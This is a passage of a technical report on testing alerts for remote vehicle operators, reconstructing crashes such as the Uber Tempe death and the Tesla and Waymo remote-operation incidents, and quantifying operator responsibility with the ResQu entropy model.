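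Silent running can test the false-alarm rate fairly quickly. If the target is at most one false alarm every four hours, 12 hours without one gives about 95% confidence that the software meets it. Finding missed dangers takes much longer, because someone has to watch the drives.

A simulator imitates remote driving better than it imitates ordinary driving, because a remote driver already sits in a stationary seat in front of screens. The company should use its own station and play back delays recorded on its own network. Khalil and Kwon did a separate analysis of the parts of their simulated routes with the most steering, because delay made the car unstable there first. A trial of lane alerts could focus on slow turns in the same way, but with people driving instead of the program that steered the car in their runs.

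Researchers can safely surprise drivers on a closed track. *Human Factors Pilot Test of the CICAS V* (2020) describes a test of an in-car warning at traffic lights. The researchers used a cover story to get 18 drivers to do various tasks at the wheel, including one just before the lights changed so that the drivers wouldn't be looking at them. A trick like this works properly only once per person, so a test with 18 drivers provides only 18 surprise trials.

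On public roads, the safety driver shouldn't know whether the alerts are on. A driver who expects the remote operator to get an alert may wait a little longer before taking over, and that alone would reduce takeovers. So the audio link must not carry the alert sound into the car.

Going through the stages in order doesn't guarantee a good alert. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Field Operational Test Final Program Report* (Sayer, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2011) describes a US programme that tested crash warnings in cars and heavy trucks, first in track and road checks, then in pilot tests, then in long field tests. The programme's independent evaluators, Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2011), still found in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Heavy-Truck Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* that 97% of the trucks' warnings about stationary objects were for things outside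 the truck's path, such as signs and bridges. A company needs a limit on false alarms that the software must meet before it moves to the next stage.

### What to measure

A trial needs at least five measures:

- Errors per 100 km, by type and severity. Reviewers should classify them from video without knowing whether the alerts were on.
- Lead time, from the moment the alert reaches the driver to the last moment when a response could still prevent the error.
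- Responses to true and false alerts, including how hard the driver brakes and whether another car is close behind.
- Errors when a hazard is present but the alert stays silent.
- Workload, from a standard questionnaire after each session and, ideally, performance on a small second task.

The company has to define these measures before the trial, because small differences in definition can change the result. Sayer's and Nodine's teams analysed the same truck test, in which 18 drivers drove for about two months with the warnings silent and eight months with them on. Sayer's team reports no effect on how often the trucks left their lane. Nodine's team reports significant reductions of 9% at 35 to 55 mph and 15% at higher speeds. Nodine's team included incomplete lane changes in its count and analysed the two speed ranges separately.

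Counting alerts is a poor way to measure errors. Nodine and colleagues estimate that the system could prevent 3,000 to 13,000 truck crashes a year in the US, based on drivers triggering fewer alerts once they could hear them. But about a quarter of the lane alerts reviewed in the study came from deliberate manoeuvres, such as changing lanes without indicating, and some drivers began to indicate more often, which reduces alerts without improving steering.

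### Why reaction time misleads

Reaction time is easy to measure, but it leaves out drivers who never react. A quick response to a false alarm also counts as a success, and the measure doesn't show whether the driver braked too lightly or much too hard.

The truck test shows that warnings can speed up drivers' reactions without making conflicts less frequent. Sayer and colleagues found that drivers closing in on a vehicle ahead responded faster with the warnings on. Yet Nodine and colleagues found no significant change in how often such conflicts occurred. At 25 to 55 mph, there were 6.9 per 100 miles without warnings and 7.4 with them. Faster reactions may still have made some conflicts less dangerous.

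An alert can also speed up reactions while making the driver less safe overall. Suppose drivers without alerts handle 95 of every 100 hazards. An alert detects 90 of the 100, and drivers handle 99% of those. But they have come to rely on the alert, so they handle only half of the ten it misses, for a total of about 94, or about one fewer than before. A trial that included only hazards the alert detected would show an improvement from 95% to 99%.

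The trial therefore has to include hazards that the alert misses, and compare how drivers handle them with how a group without alerts handles the same hazards. These hazards should be staged in the simulator, late in the session, after drivers have had time to start relying on the alert. Showing a fall from 95% to 80% in the share handled takes about 73 of these hazards in each group, and more if each driver meets several.

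Alerts also miss hazards in ordinary driving. In the truck test, only 38% of near-crashes triggered an alert, partly because the system withheld alerts when the driver was already braking or indicating. Nodine and colleagues also looked for over-reliance in video clips of alerts. Among the long-distance drivers, the share of clips showing a secondary task such as eating or phoning rose from 55% to 61% once the warnings were on. Sayer and colleagues concluded that drivers did not rely on the system. The clips can't show whether that is true, because they cover only moments that triggered an alert.

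### How far people have to drive

Errors are rare enough that a road trial has to be long. If errors occur independently, the distance needed in each group is:

7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ is the error rate without alerts and r₂ is the rate with them. The 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and requiring an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the test's power). Medical trials compare rates of illness in the same way, as in *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*.

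Vay's trainees had one takeover every 78 km, or 1.28 per 100 km. A 30% reduction would lower this to 0.90. By the formula, each group would have to drive about 11,600 km, or roughly 525 hours at the trainees' average speed. Together, the two groups would drive 60% farther than all of Vay's trainees did in 16 months.

A trial needs about 148 errors in the control group to show a 30% reduction, however common errors are. The rarer they are, the farther the group must drive to reach that number.

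| What the trial counts | Rate without alerts | Reduction to detect | Distance per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All takeovers, average trainee | One per 78 km | 50% | 3,700 km |
| All takeovers, average trainee | One per 78 km | 30% | 11,600 km |
| Three main kinds of error, after 200 km of experience | One per 290 km | 30% | 43,000 km |
| Lane departures in slow turns, first 200 km | One per 197 km | 30% | 29,100 km |
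| Lane departures in slow turns, after 200 km | One per 5,080 km | 30% | 752,000 km |
| Harsh braking | One per 4.7 km | 30% | 700 km |

The three main kinds of error are late braking for signs, leaving the lane and responding poorly to other road users. Hans and Adamy attribute about 35 such errors to trainees with more than 200 km of experience, who together drove 10,159 km.

Software that measures how far the car strays from its lane in every turn is a more practical way to test a turn alert than counting takeovers. Even in the first 200 km, when lane departures in turns are most common, a trial based on takeovers would need almost 150 new trainees in each group, which is unrealistic. Takeovers can still be used to check that nothing has become worse.

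Harsh braking happens often enough to measure in a short trial, and Hans and Adamy suggest it as an early sign of errors that might need a takeover. But it could be a misleading measure for a braking alert. If the alert makes drivers brake hard and stop in time, harsh braking will rise even though takeovers fall.

### When errors cluster by driver

The formula treats every kilometre as equally informative, but some people make far more errors than others. In Vay's data, a few drivers with slightly more takeovers at around 500 km made the average there noticeably less certain. If several of the more error-prone drivers happen to be in the group without alerts, the alerts will look more effective than they are.

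Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that allows for this:

drivers per group = 1 + 7.84 × [(r₁ + r₂) ÷ d + k² × (r₁² + r₂²)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here d is the distance each person drives, and k is the standard deviation of drivers' underlying error rates divided by their average. Hans and Adamy don't report k, so it has to be a guess.

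If each person drives 500 km and all drivers are equally good, each group needs 25 drivers. If drivers vary in skill with k = 0.5, each group needs 57, who would together cover 28,500 km. Longer drives would reduce the number needed, but not below 34 per group. Vay's record has only 25 trainees in total.

### Separating learning from the effect of the alert

Trainees improve so much with practice that a simple before-and-after comparison is nearly worthless. In Vay's record, the three main kinds of error fell from 2.7 per 100 km in the first 200 km to 0.34 per 100 km afterwards. If the company had switched on an alert at 200 km that had no effect, the alert would have seemed to prevent 87% of these errors.

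Waiting until drivers have more experience helps, but it is hard to say how long to wait. Hans and colleagues found that efficiency improved mainly in the first 300 km. In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues questioned 16 working remote drivers and interviewed four. Some felt they had adapted to the delay after one or two drives, others after a couple of months, and one interviewee said full adjustment took up to six months.

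In a crossed design, every driver works both with and without the alerts, and half of them start with the alerts on. Comparing each driver's results in the two conditions removes most of the effect of differences in skill between drivers. Twenty-five drivers could be enough if each drives about 460 km in each condition and the alerts reduce everyone's errors by a similar proportion. Trainees would learn a lot over that distance, so it's better to switch the alerts on and off by day, in a random order, than to have one long block of each condition.

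Frequently switching the alerts on and off can also distort the results. Drivers may keep a good habit they learned from the alerts, which makes the alerts look less useful, or they may drive worse without an alert they have come to rely on, which makes the alerts look more useful. A randomised design avoids this by giving each driver only one condition, but it needs more drivers. The company should assign drivers at random within each level of experience and include everyone it assigned in the analysis, even those who leave early.

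The US field tests always ran the silent period first. The truck test began in February in the Detroit area, so the weather probably improved around when the warnings came on. In the car test, 108 people each drove a borrowed Honda for 12 days without warnings, then 28 days with them. Lane departures fell from 14.6 to 7.6 per 100 miles. A drop this large is probably mostly due to the warnings, but the drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car.

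### How the published studies measure up

None of the main experiments on remote driving meets all these standards.

| Study | People | Vehicle | Main weakness as evidence on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kallioniemi and colleagues | 24 | Simulated military vehicle | Drivers knew which warnings to expect |
| Graf and colleagues | 32 | Simulator | No alarms and no other traffic |
| Hosseini | 4 per test | Simulator | Too few people to generalise |
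| Schimpe | 32 novices | One-tenth-scale car | 15 minutes of driving each |
| Kuczma and colleagues | 18, mostly students | Real vehicle in a car park | Three measured laps each and no alarms |
| Hans and Adamy | 25 trainees | Real cars on public streets | No comparison with and without alerts |

Small trials can detect only large effects. Schimpe's speed limit cut collisions from 43 to 6, which is convincing even though the test used a toy-sized car. Kuczma and colleagues recorded about 26 collisions with cameras alone. To show a 30% reduction, they would have needed 148, which would have taken roughly 100 laps with each view. They also removed about 7% of their data as outliers so that extreme manoeuvres wouldn't distort the results, but in a safety trial those manoeuvres may matter most.

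Studies of remote operation rarely use real vehicles. Kuczma and colleagues list 20 earlier studies, eight of which used one. The list gives the number of participants for only three of those eight, and each had eight people. The list is incomplete, since another experiment had 57 people manoeuvre a real vehicle, but it seems broadly representative.

Researchers have studied experienced operators mostly by asking for their opinions. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), 14 people, most with extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, tried out an interface over Zoom. The 36 participants in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) clicked through an online prototype. Such studies can reveal a confusing screen, but not an alert that comes half a second too late. The drivers whom Hardin and colleagues interviewed felt that their existing views and alerts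 were good enough to detect stressful situations, but they couldn't have reported hazards they never noticed.

### Alert fatigue over weeks

None of the studies reviewed has measured alert fatigue in remote drivers over weeks. Colley and colleagues call for data on longer exposure, and Kuczma and colleagues plan longer studies.

The closest evidence comes from the truck drivers, who received roughly 87,000 alerts over eight months. At 35 to 55 mph, they still left their lane less often in the last two months than before the warnings began, 0.77 times per mile instead of 0.87. Above 55 mph, the improvement was no longer statistically significant by then. The lower-speed result suggests that drivers don't inevitably stop responding to lane warnings. But 90% of the trucks' lane alerts followed a real lane crossing, while most alerts from the detector in the Vay example would be false.

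A remote driving trial could run for two or three months and randomly assign drivers to a higher or lower rate of false alarms. A driver working 25 hours a week with that detector would hear only about six true alerts in that time. Twenty drivers would together hear nearly 130 a week, enough to track the group's average response but not each driver's.

Tiredness could be mistaken for alert fatigue, especially in remote driving. Of the drivers Hardin and colleagues questioned, 69% found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. The trial should therefore compare drivers' responses at the start of their shifts across weeks. It should also time their responses to hazards they notice without an alert, because alert fatigue shouldn't slow those responses.

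## Reconstructing what the person and the system did in a crash

An investigator has to explain a single crash, whereas researchers running a trial can average results over thousands of kilometres. The operator and the software may both have acted within the same two or three seconds, and whether the investigator can work out what each of them did depends on what the company recorded.

### Five questions

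An investigator can work through these questions in order:

1. What did the system detect, and when? This includes what the software took the object to be and where it expected the object to go. Software may detect something seconds before it treats it as a hazard.
2. What did the station show the operator? The investigator needs the picture and sounds as they reached the desk, with their delay, as well as the original recording from the car.
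3. What could the operator still have done? The time budget gives a first answer.
4. What did the operator do? This covers where they were looking, what they pressed and whether the command reached the brakes.
5. Who chose the settings? Someone decided on the alert threshold, the top speed, the number of cars per operator and whether automatic braking was on.

The order helps prevent premature blame. An operator who failed to brake for a pedestrian looks careless if investigators don't yet know that the screen had frozen.

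Hindsight can especially bias the answer to the third question, because the investigator already knows where the pedestrian was. One way to avoid this is to show the video to other operators on the same station, mixed in with uneventful drives, and record when they react.

### Records and clocks

The fullest public example of such an investigation is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), about a death in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators combined data from the automated driving system, video from inside and outside the car, the car's factory-fitted recorders and phone records. The table adapts this list of sources to remote operation.

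| Record | Where to make it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Every detected object, its type and its forecast path | Vehicle | When an alert first became possible |
| Alerts sent and alerts held back, with the threshold and software version | Vehicle and control room | Whether an alert was late, filtered out or never triggered |
| Capture and display time of each video frame, and a recording of the screens | Vehicle and control room | What the operator could see |
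| Pedal, wheel and button inputs, and when the vehicle received and carried out each one | Vehicle and control room | Whether the person, the network or the brakes caused a delay |
| Who or what was controlling the steering and brakes | Vehicle | Whether a person was driving |
| Video of the operator, and their other open requests | Control room | Where their attention was |
| Changes to settings, with the name of whoever approved them | Company | Who accepted the risk |

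The vehicle and the control room have separate clocks, and a small difference between them can reverse the recorded order of events. If the control room's clock runs 0.3 s ahead and the operator presses the brake 0.1 s before the vehicle starts braking by itself, the combined log will show the vehicle acting first.

Two computers can estimate the difference between their clocks by exchanging messages and assuming that each direction takes half the round trip. That assumption may be poor on a mobile network. If messages took 300 ms one way and 80 ms back, as on Motional's link, the estimate would be off by 110 ms, and a car at 35 mph travels 1.7 m in that time. It is better for both ends to get their time from navigation satellites and to log any loss of that signal.

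The company also has to decide what makes the system save its data. The airbags didn't deploy in the Tempe crash, or when a remote operator drove a Tesla into a tree stump in Houston, so a recorder triggered only by airbags would miss such cases. A recorder triggered only by contact would miss others, such as when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin without hitting anything. The system should save data after any contact, hard braking, intervention or complaint.

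A few seconds of data are not enough either. The Volvo's own modules kept 8 to 15 seconds, but the Tempe investigators needed data from the whole 39-minute drive to understand what the person at the wheel had been doing. When an operator handles many vehicles, the company should keep the record of the whole shift.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's software hit and killed a woman in Tempe who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The crash did not involve remote operation, as a safety driver sat at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact.

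| Time before impact | Speed | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detects the woman but classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Classes her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
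| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Loses control to the driver | Starts to steer |

The driver braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The software detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

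The alert came too late to help the driver. The car travelled 3.6 m in 0.2 s, and she had already looked up. Even in this well-documented case, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its slowdown before she took control.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. It calculates that the car would have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 s of leaving a bend, but this limit seems too strict. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 s needed to stop from the time to impact, as if the car kept its original speed while braking. Based on the distance of 243 feet (74 m), the driver had about 2.6 s before she needed to brake.

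From the video alone, investigators would have estimated much less time, because the woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. When police restaged the scene at the same hour, an officer in the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m). The officer knew to look for someone, so this is the greatest distance at which a driver could have seen her. In remote driving, a recording could instead overstate what the operator could see, because the version stored in the vehicle may be clearer than the compressed picture at the desk.

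The driver told investigators that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the place where she kept her phone. A company investigating a crash of a remotely operated vehicle might likewise need evidence from devices it doesn't control.

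Uber chose most of the settings that mattered. It delayed emergency braking for one second because it feared false alarms, and it gave the driver no alert when the delay began. If the software still couldn't avoid a collision after that second within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

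About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It rarely checked the video from its driver-facing cameras, even though its checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video.

### What could have saved the pedestrian

The software detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact. An alert at that moment would have come too late for the driver to stop, because with a one-second reaction time she would have started braking with only 0.2 s left.

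According to Volvo's simulation, its collision warning would have come 2.5 s before impact. The car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², so it could stop in time if braking began at least 1.1 s before the projected impact. A driver who reacted in 1.0 s could therefore have stopped, and one who took 1.5 s would have hit the woman at about 14 mph. With a total delay of 0.3 s, a remote driver who reacted in 1.0 s would have had only 0.1 s to spare.

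An alert about the driver's attention might have worked better. Her last look down began six seconds before impact, so an alarm after three seconds would have left her about three seconds to react. It would also have sounded many times earlier in the drive, including during a 26.5-second glance on the same stretch of road. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

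The case for automatic braking is stronger. Volvo simulated 20 ways the woman might have moved, and its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car in the crash was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track at the actual speed, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

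Removing the one-second wait alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly, because Uber's own software could increase the braking rate by only 5 m/s² each second. A calculation from the NTSB's speeds gives an impact speed of about 35 mph, instead of 39 mph, for braking under that limit from 1.2 s before impact, and about 14 mph for full braking after a 0.2 s brake lag. Uber later removed the wait and raised the limit to 20 m/s² each second.

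The driver faced criminal charges, but the company did not. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in March 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable, and the company had already settled with members of the victim's family. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, but its findings don't determine legal fault.

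The records can't show how she would have responded to an earlier alert. A driver absorbed in a programme might have taken much longer than 1.5 s, or might have looked up at once.

### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in these reports by November 2026. A remote operator was driving in five of them.

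Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes the first two, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the third.

| Date and place | Speed | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | The operator took over a stopped car, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | One minor injury |
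| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | The operator took over a stopped car and drove straight into a construction barricade | Scraped bodywork and tyre |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | The car went onto a grassy slope while leaving a dead-end street, and hit a hidden tree stump as the operator tried to recover it | Property damage |

Tesla had told Senator Markey that its remote operators never exceed 10 mph. These speeds are consistent with that limit, which kept the damage small but didn't prevent the collisions.

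Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the written account of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information, while other operators of automated vehicles published theirs. Without the accounts, the first two crashes looked like failures of the automated driving system, because Tesla had not listed a remote operator in the driver-type field. According to Motorhead, Tesla also reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. A log needs to record separately who is steering and braking and whether the automated system is on.

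A company's written account can also conflict with its data. In a June 2026 crash in Austin, which did not involve a remote operator, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped but entered its movement as "Backing". Late reports also make such details harder to check. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) questions Tesla about numerous reports it submitted several months or more after the crashes.

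Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky the practice is.

### Could an alert have helped Tesla's operators?

An alert could plausibly have helped with the fence and the barricade, since both were stationary. At 9 mph, a remote driver needs about 6.6 m to stop, assuming a total delay of 0.3 s, a one-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s². Automatic braking at the same rate would stop the car in about 1.3 m, plus the distance it travels before the brakes respond.

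The barricade was probably far enough away for automatic braking to work. The operator started from a standstill, and a car accelerating briskly, at 2 m/s², takes two seconds and 4 m to reach 9 mph. An alert that sounded as the car moved off might have been just early enough. In the first crash, the car mounted a kerb before it hit the fence, which was an earlier warning sign. Software could stop a remotely driven car at a kerb and require the operator to confirm before continuing.

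The Houston crash is harder to reconstruct. Grass may have hidden the stump from both the cameras and the operator, so a collision alert system may have had nothing to detect. An alert that the car had left the paved road could have prompted the operator to stop and send someone to the car. But the operator may already have known that the car was on the slope and judged it safe to continue.

The published accounts don't show that an alert failed. They omit whether the cars detected the obstacles, whether the stations displayed or sounded anything, and whether automatic emergency braking works when a remote operator is driving. They also leave out the delay, the picture the operator had and the commands the operator sent. Without those details, an investigator can't tell whether an operator missed the barricade, misjudged its position or braked too late.

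It is also unclear what the safety monitors inside the two Austin cars could have done. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places them behind the wheel, but Tesla launched the Austin service with monitors in the passenger seat, where they couldn't reach the pedals.

That question does not arise with Tesla's newer Cybercab, which has carried paying passengers in Austin since September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. If a remote operator makes a mistake, nobody inside can correct it with ordinary controls, and there may be no employee on board to describe what happened.

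### The wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's preliminary report confirms that, in Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car, which then passed a school bus that was loading passengers.

The car had detected enough to stop. It was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, in daylight and clear weather, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the lane beside it. After the car sent its question, another vehicle passed before the assistant replied. The NTSB doesn't give the response time, but the car was stationary, so the assistant didn't need to answer within a second or two.

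The car lacked a rule that would have kept it stopped despite the answer. An earlier alert would have made no difference, because the question arrived while the car could still wait, and nothing in the public account suggests that an alert failed. Automatic emergency braking would not have helped either, since there was no collision to prevent.

For example, the car could have stayed where it was until the stop arms folded away or a second assistant confirmed the answer. Waiting unnecessarily causes a short delay and may hold up traffic, but passing a loading school bus could kill a child. This rule would work only if the car still recognised the stop arms when the answer arrived, and the NTSB hasn't reported whether it did.

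Separate questions might also have helped. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The assistant might also have been unable to see the signals. Asking separately about the bus, the lights and the stop arms, with "can't tell" as an option, would reduce the chance of a mistake and let an investigator see which part the assistant got wrong.

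A month before this case, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after its cars passed stopped school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 such cases since the start of the school year. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't say whether this car had the update or whether the update affected when it sent a request for help. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the problem recurred on 25 March.

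Cameras on the bus can help establish what happened in the street, independently of Waymo's records, but they can't show what the assistant in Michigan saw. For that, investigators need the exact pictures displayed. They also need to know how old the pictures were, whether the assistant could zoom in or replay them, and how many other requests were waiting. The type of picture matters too, because the bus's red lights were flashing and could have appeared to be off in a still image taken between flashes.

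## Judging how much responsibility the operator bears

Complete records can show that an alert sounded and the operator didn't brake, but someone still has to judge how much the operator contributed to the outcome. An operator who follows a nearly perfect alert contributes little, whatever their job title. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University quantified this idea in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). In their measure, the operator's causal responsibility is lower when an observer could better predict the operator's actions from the alerts alone.

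### Calculating the score

The calculation uses entropy, the average surprise of an uncertain event, measured in bits. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), which is the number of times you halve 1 to reach p. Heads on a fair coin has a probability of 1/2, so its surprise is 1 bit. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

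Suppose a remote driver brakes in one situation out of eight. Braking has a surprise of 3 bits and not braking has only 0.19, so the entropy is:

(1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19) = 0.54 bits

This is lower than the 1 bit of a coin toss because the driver is easier to predict. Someone who always guessed "won't brake" would be right seven times out of eight.

An observer who also knows whether an alert sounded can usually predict the driver better. If X is the driver's action and Y is the alert, H(X) is the entropy of the action and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the observer knows about the alert. The responsibility score is:

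H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

The measure of the operator's responsibility is 0 if the alert completely determines the action, and 1 if knowing about the alert doesn't help predict the action at all.

The table compares two drivers who each get an alert in 10% of situations.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes when an alert sounds | 80% | 99% |
| Brakes when no alert sounds | 5% | 0.1% |
| Brakes overall | 12.5% | 10.0% |
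| Entropy of the action | 0.544 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Entropy left once the alert is known | 0.330 bits | 0.018 bits |
| Responsibility score | 0.61 | 0.04 |

For Driver A, the entropy is 0.722 bits in situations with an alert and 0.286 in those without. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives the 0.330 in the table. Driver A often brakes without an alert and sometimes doesn't brake with one, which means much of the braking reflects the driver's own judgement. Driver B does almost exactly what the alert indicates.

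The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the action and the alert together. The 2019 paper by Douer and Meyer misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X), which would give Driver A a score of 0.47.

If the vehicle can brake by itself, the calculation should use the vehicle's braking instead of the driver's. Suppose Driver A's car brakes automatically whenever an alert sounds. The driver behaves as before, but the score falls from 0.61 to 0.43, because the driver's choices now matter only when there is no alert.

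### Predictions and laboratory results

Douer and Meyer used signal detection theory to work out how a perfectly rational operator would combine an alert with their own observations. If the alert is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility score falls below 0.2, and at three times as sensitive the score is close to 0. When the two are equally sensitive, the score is between 0.4 and 0.6 if both are good. If both are poor, the score is between 0.6 and 0.8, because a poor alert adds little to the operator's own observations.

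The score also depends on the alert threshold. When the alert is three times as sensitive as the operator and both weigh errors in the same way, the score is below 0.1. If their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, the score rises to between 0.4 and 0.5. A company that sets a very low threshold to avoid misses therefore leaves the operator to decide which alerts to believe.

Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on students who played quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. The students decided whether a rectangle on the screen was a short, intact item or a long, defective one. The lengths overlapped, so the students could not always tell. A red or green light showed how the software had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

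In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a less accurate light and an accurate one. Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which made them less accurate inspectors.

| Student | Light | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 0.87 | 0.85 |
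| Accurate | Accurate | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The less accurate students trusted their own judgement too much. They should nearly always have followed the accurate light, and they would have done better by copying it and ignoring the rectangles.

In the second experiment, 30 less accurate students used two accurate lights with different thresholds. One threshold suited the students' incentives, while the other was so low that the light was red about 80% of the time and only 51% of the red lights were correct. The students' average score was 0.43 with the suitable threshold (predicted 0.12) and 0.85 with the low one (predicted 0.73).

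Across both experiments, the predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98. The model ranked the conditions well, but in two of the six conditions the measured score was more than three times the prediction. The students also had 30 seconds to look at each rectangle, far longer than a remote driver has to respond to a pedestrian.

The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately, as their ratings rose and fell with the measured scores. They seemed to base the ratings mostly on how good they thought the software was. A remote driver who overestimates the alert system might therefore feel less responsible than they should.

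### Blame in a cheese factory

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a real workplace, a dairy in Israel. When a sensor indicates that one of 30 milk tanks is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a tank is empty when it still contains milk.

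The alert is right 99.975% of the time, while operators estimate that they can tell unaided whether a tank is empty about 90% of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty in more than 99.7% of cases. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750. An operator who doubts the alert therefore has an expected loss of about 11 shekels if they flush and 748 if they check. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a responsibility score of zero.

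The researchers asked five employees about a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. In another story, the operator checked a tank and found that the alert was correct. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay, so an operator there could be blamed either for obeying an alert or for doubting it.

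Douer and colleagues describe these ratings as anecdotal. The supervisor in the story about the ruined milk also had a reasonable point. The supervisor had filled the tank only half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. Someone who knew this should have doubted the alert, and the operator could have called the supervisor. But the tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, so calling about each one would be impractical. The company was responsible for showing the time of the last refill beside the alert, which would have been a better solution.

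Laboratory evidence on how observers judge operators is more mixed. The students in the factory experiments rated another person's responsibility much like their own. In a later experiment, Douer and Meyer (2022, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*) had one person in each pair do the task while the other watched. Both gave broadly similar assessments of the responsibility held by the person doing the task. But the people doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system, and the observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities.

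### When the operator's abilities change

The original measure assumes that the operator's abilities stay the same, which is unrealistic over a long shift. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extended it to changing situations by modelling how strongly the automation influences the person's decision. An accurate alert has a large influence only on a person who is less able to detect the hazard, because someone who can already see it clearly is unlikely to change their mind.

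Fatigue can sharply change the operator's share of responsibility, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff". A remote driver might contribute a lot themselves in the morning but mostly follow the alerts by the end of the shift, even though their duties remain the same. If the company counts on the driver to catch what the alerts miss, it needs to know when the driver can no longer realistically do so.

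### Limits of the score

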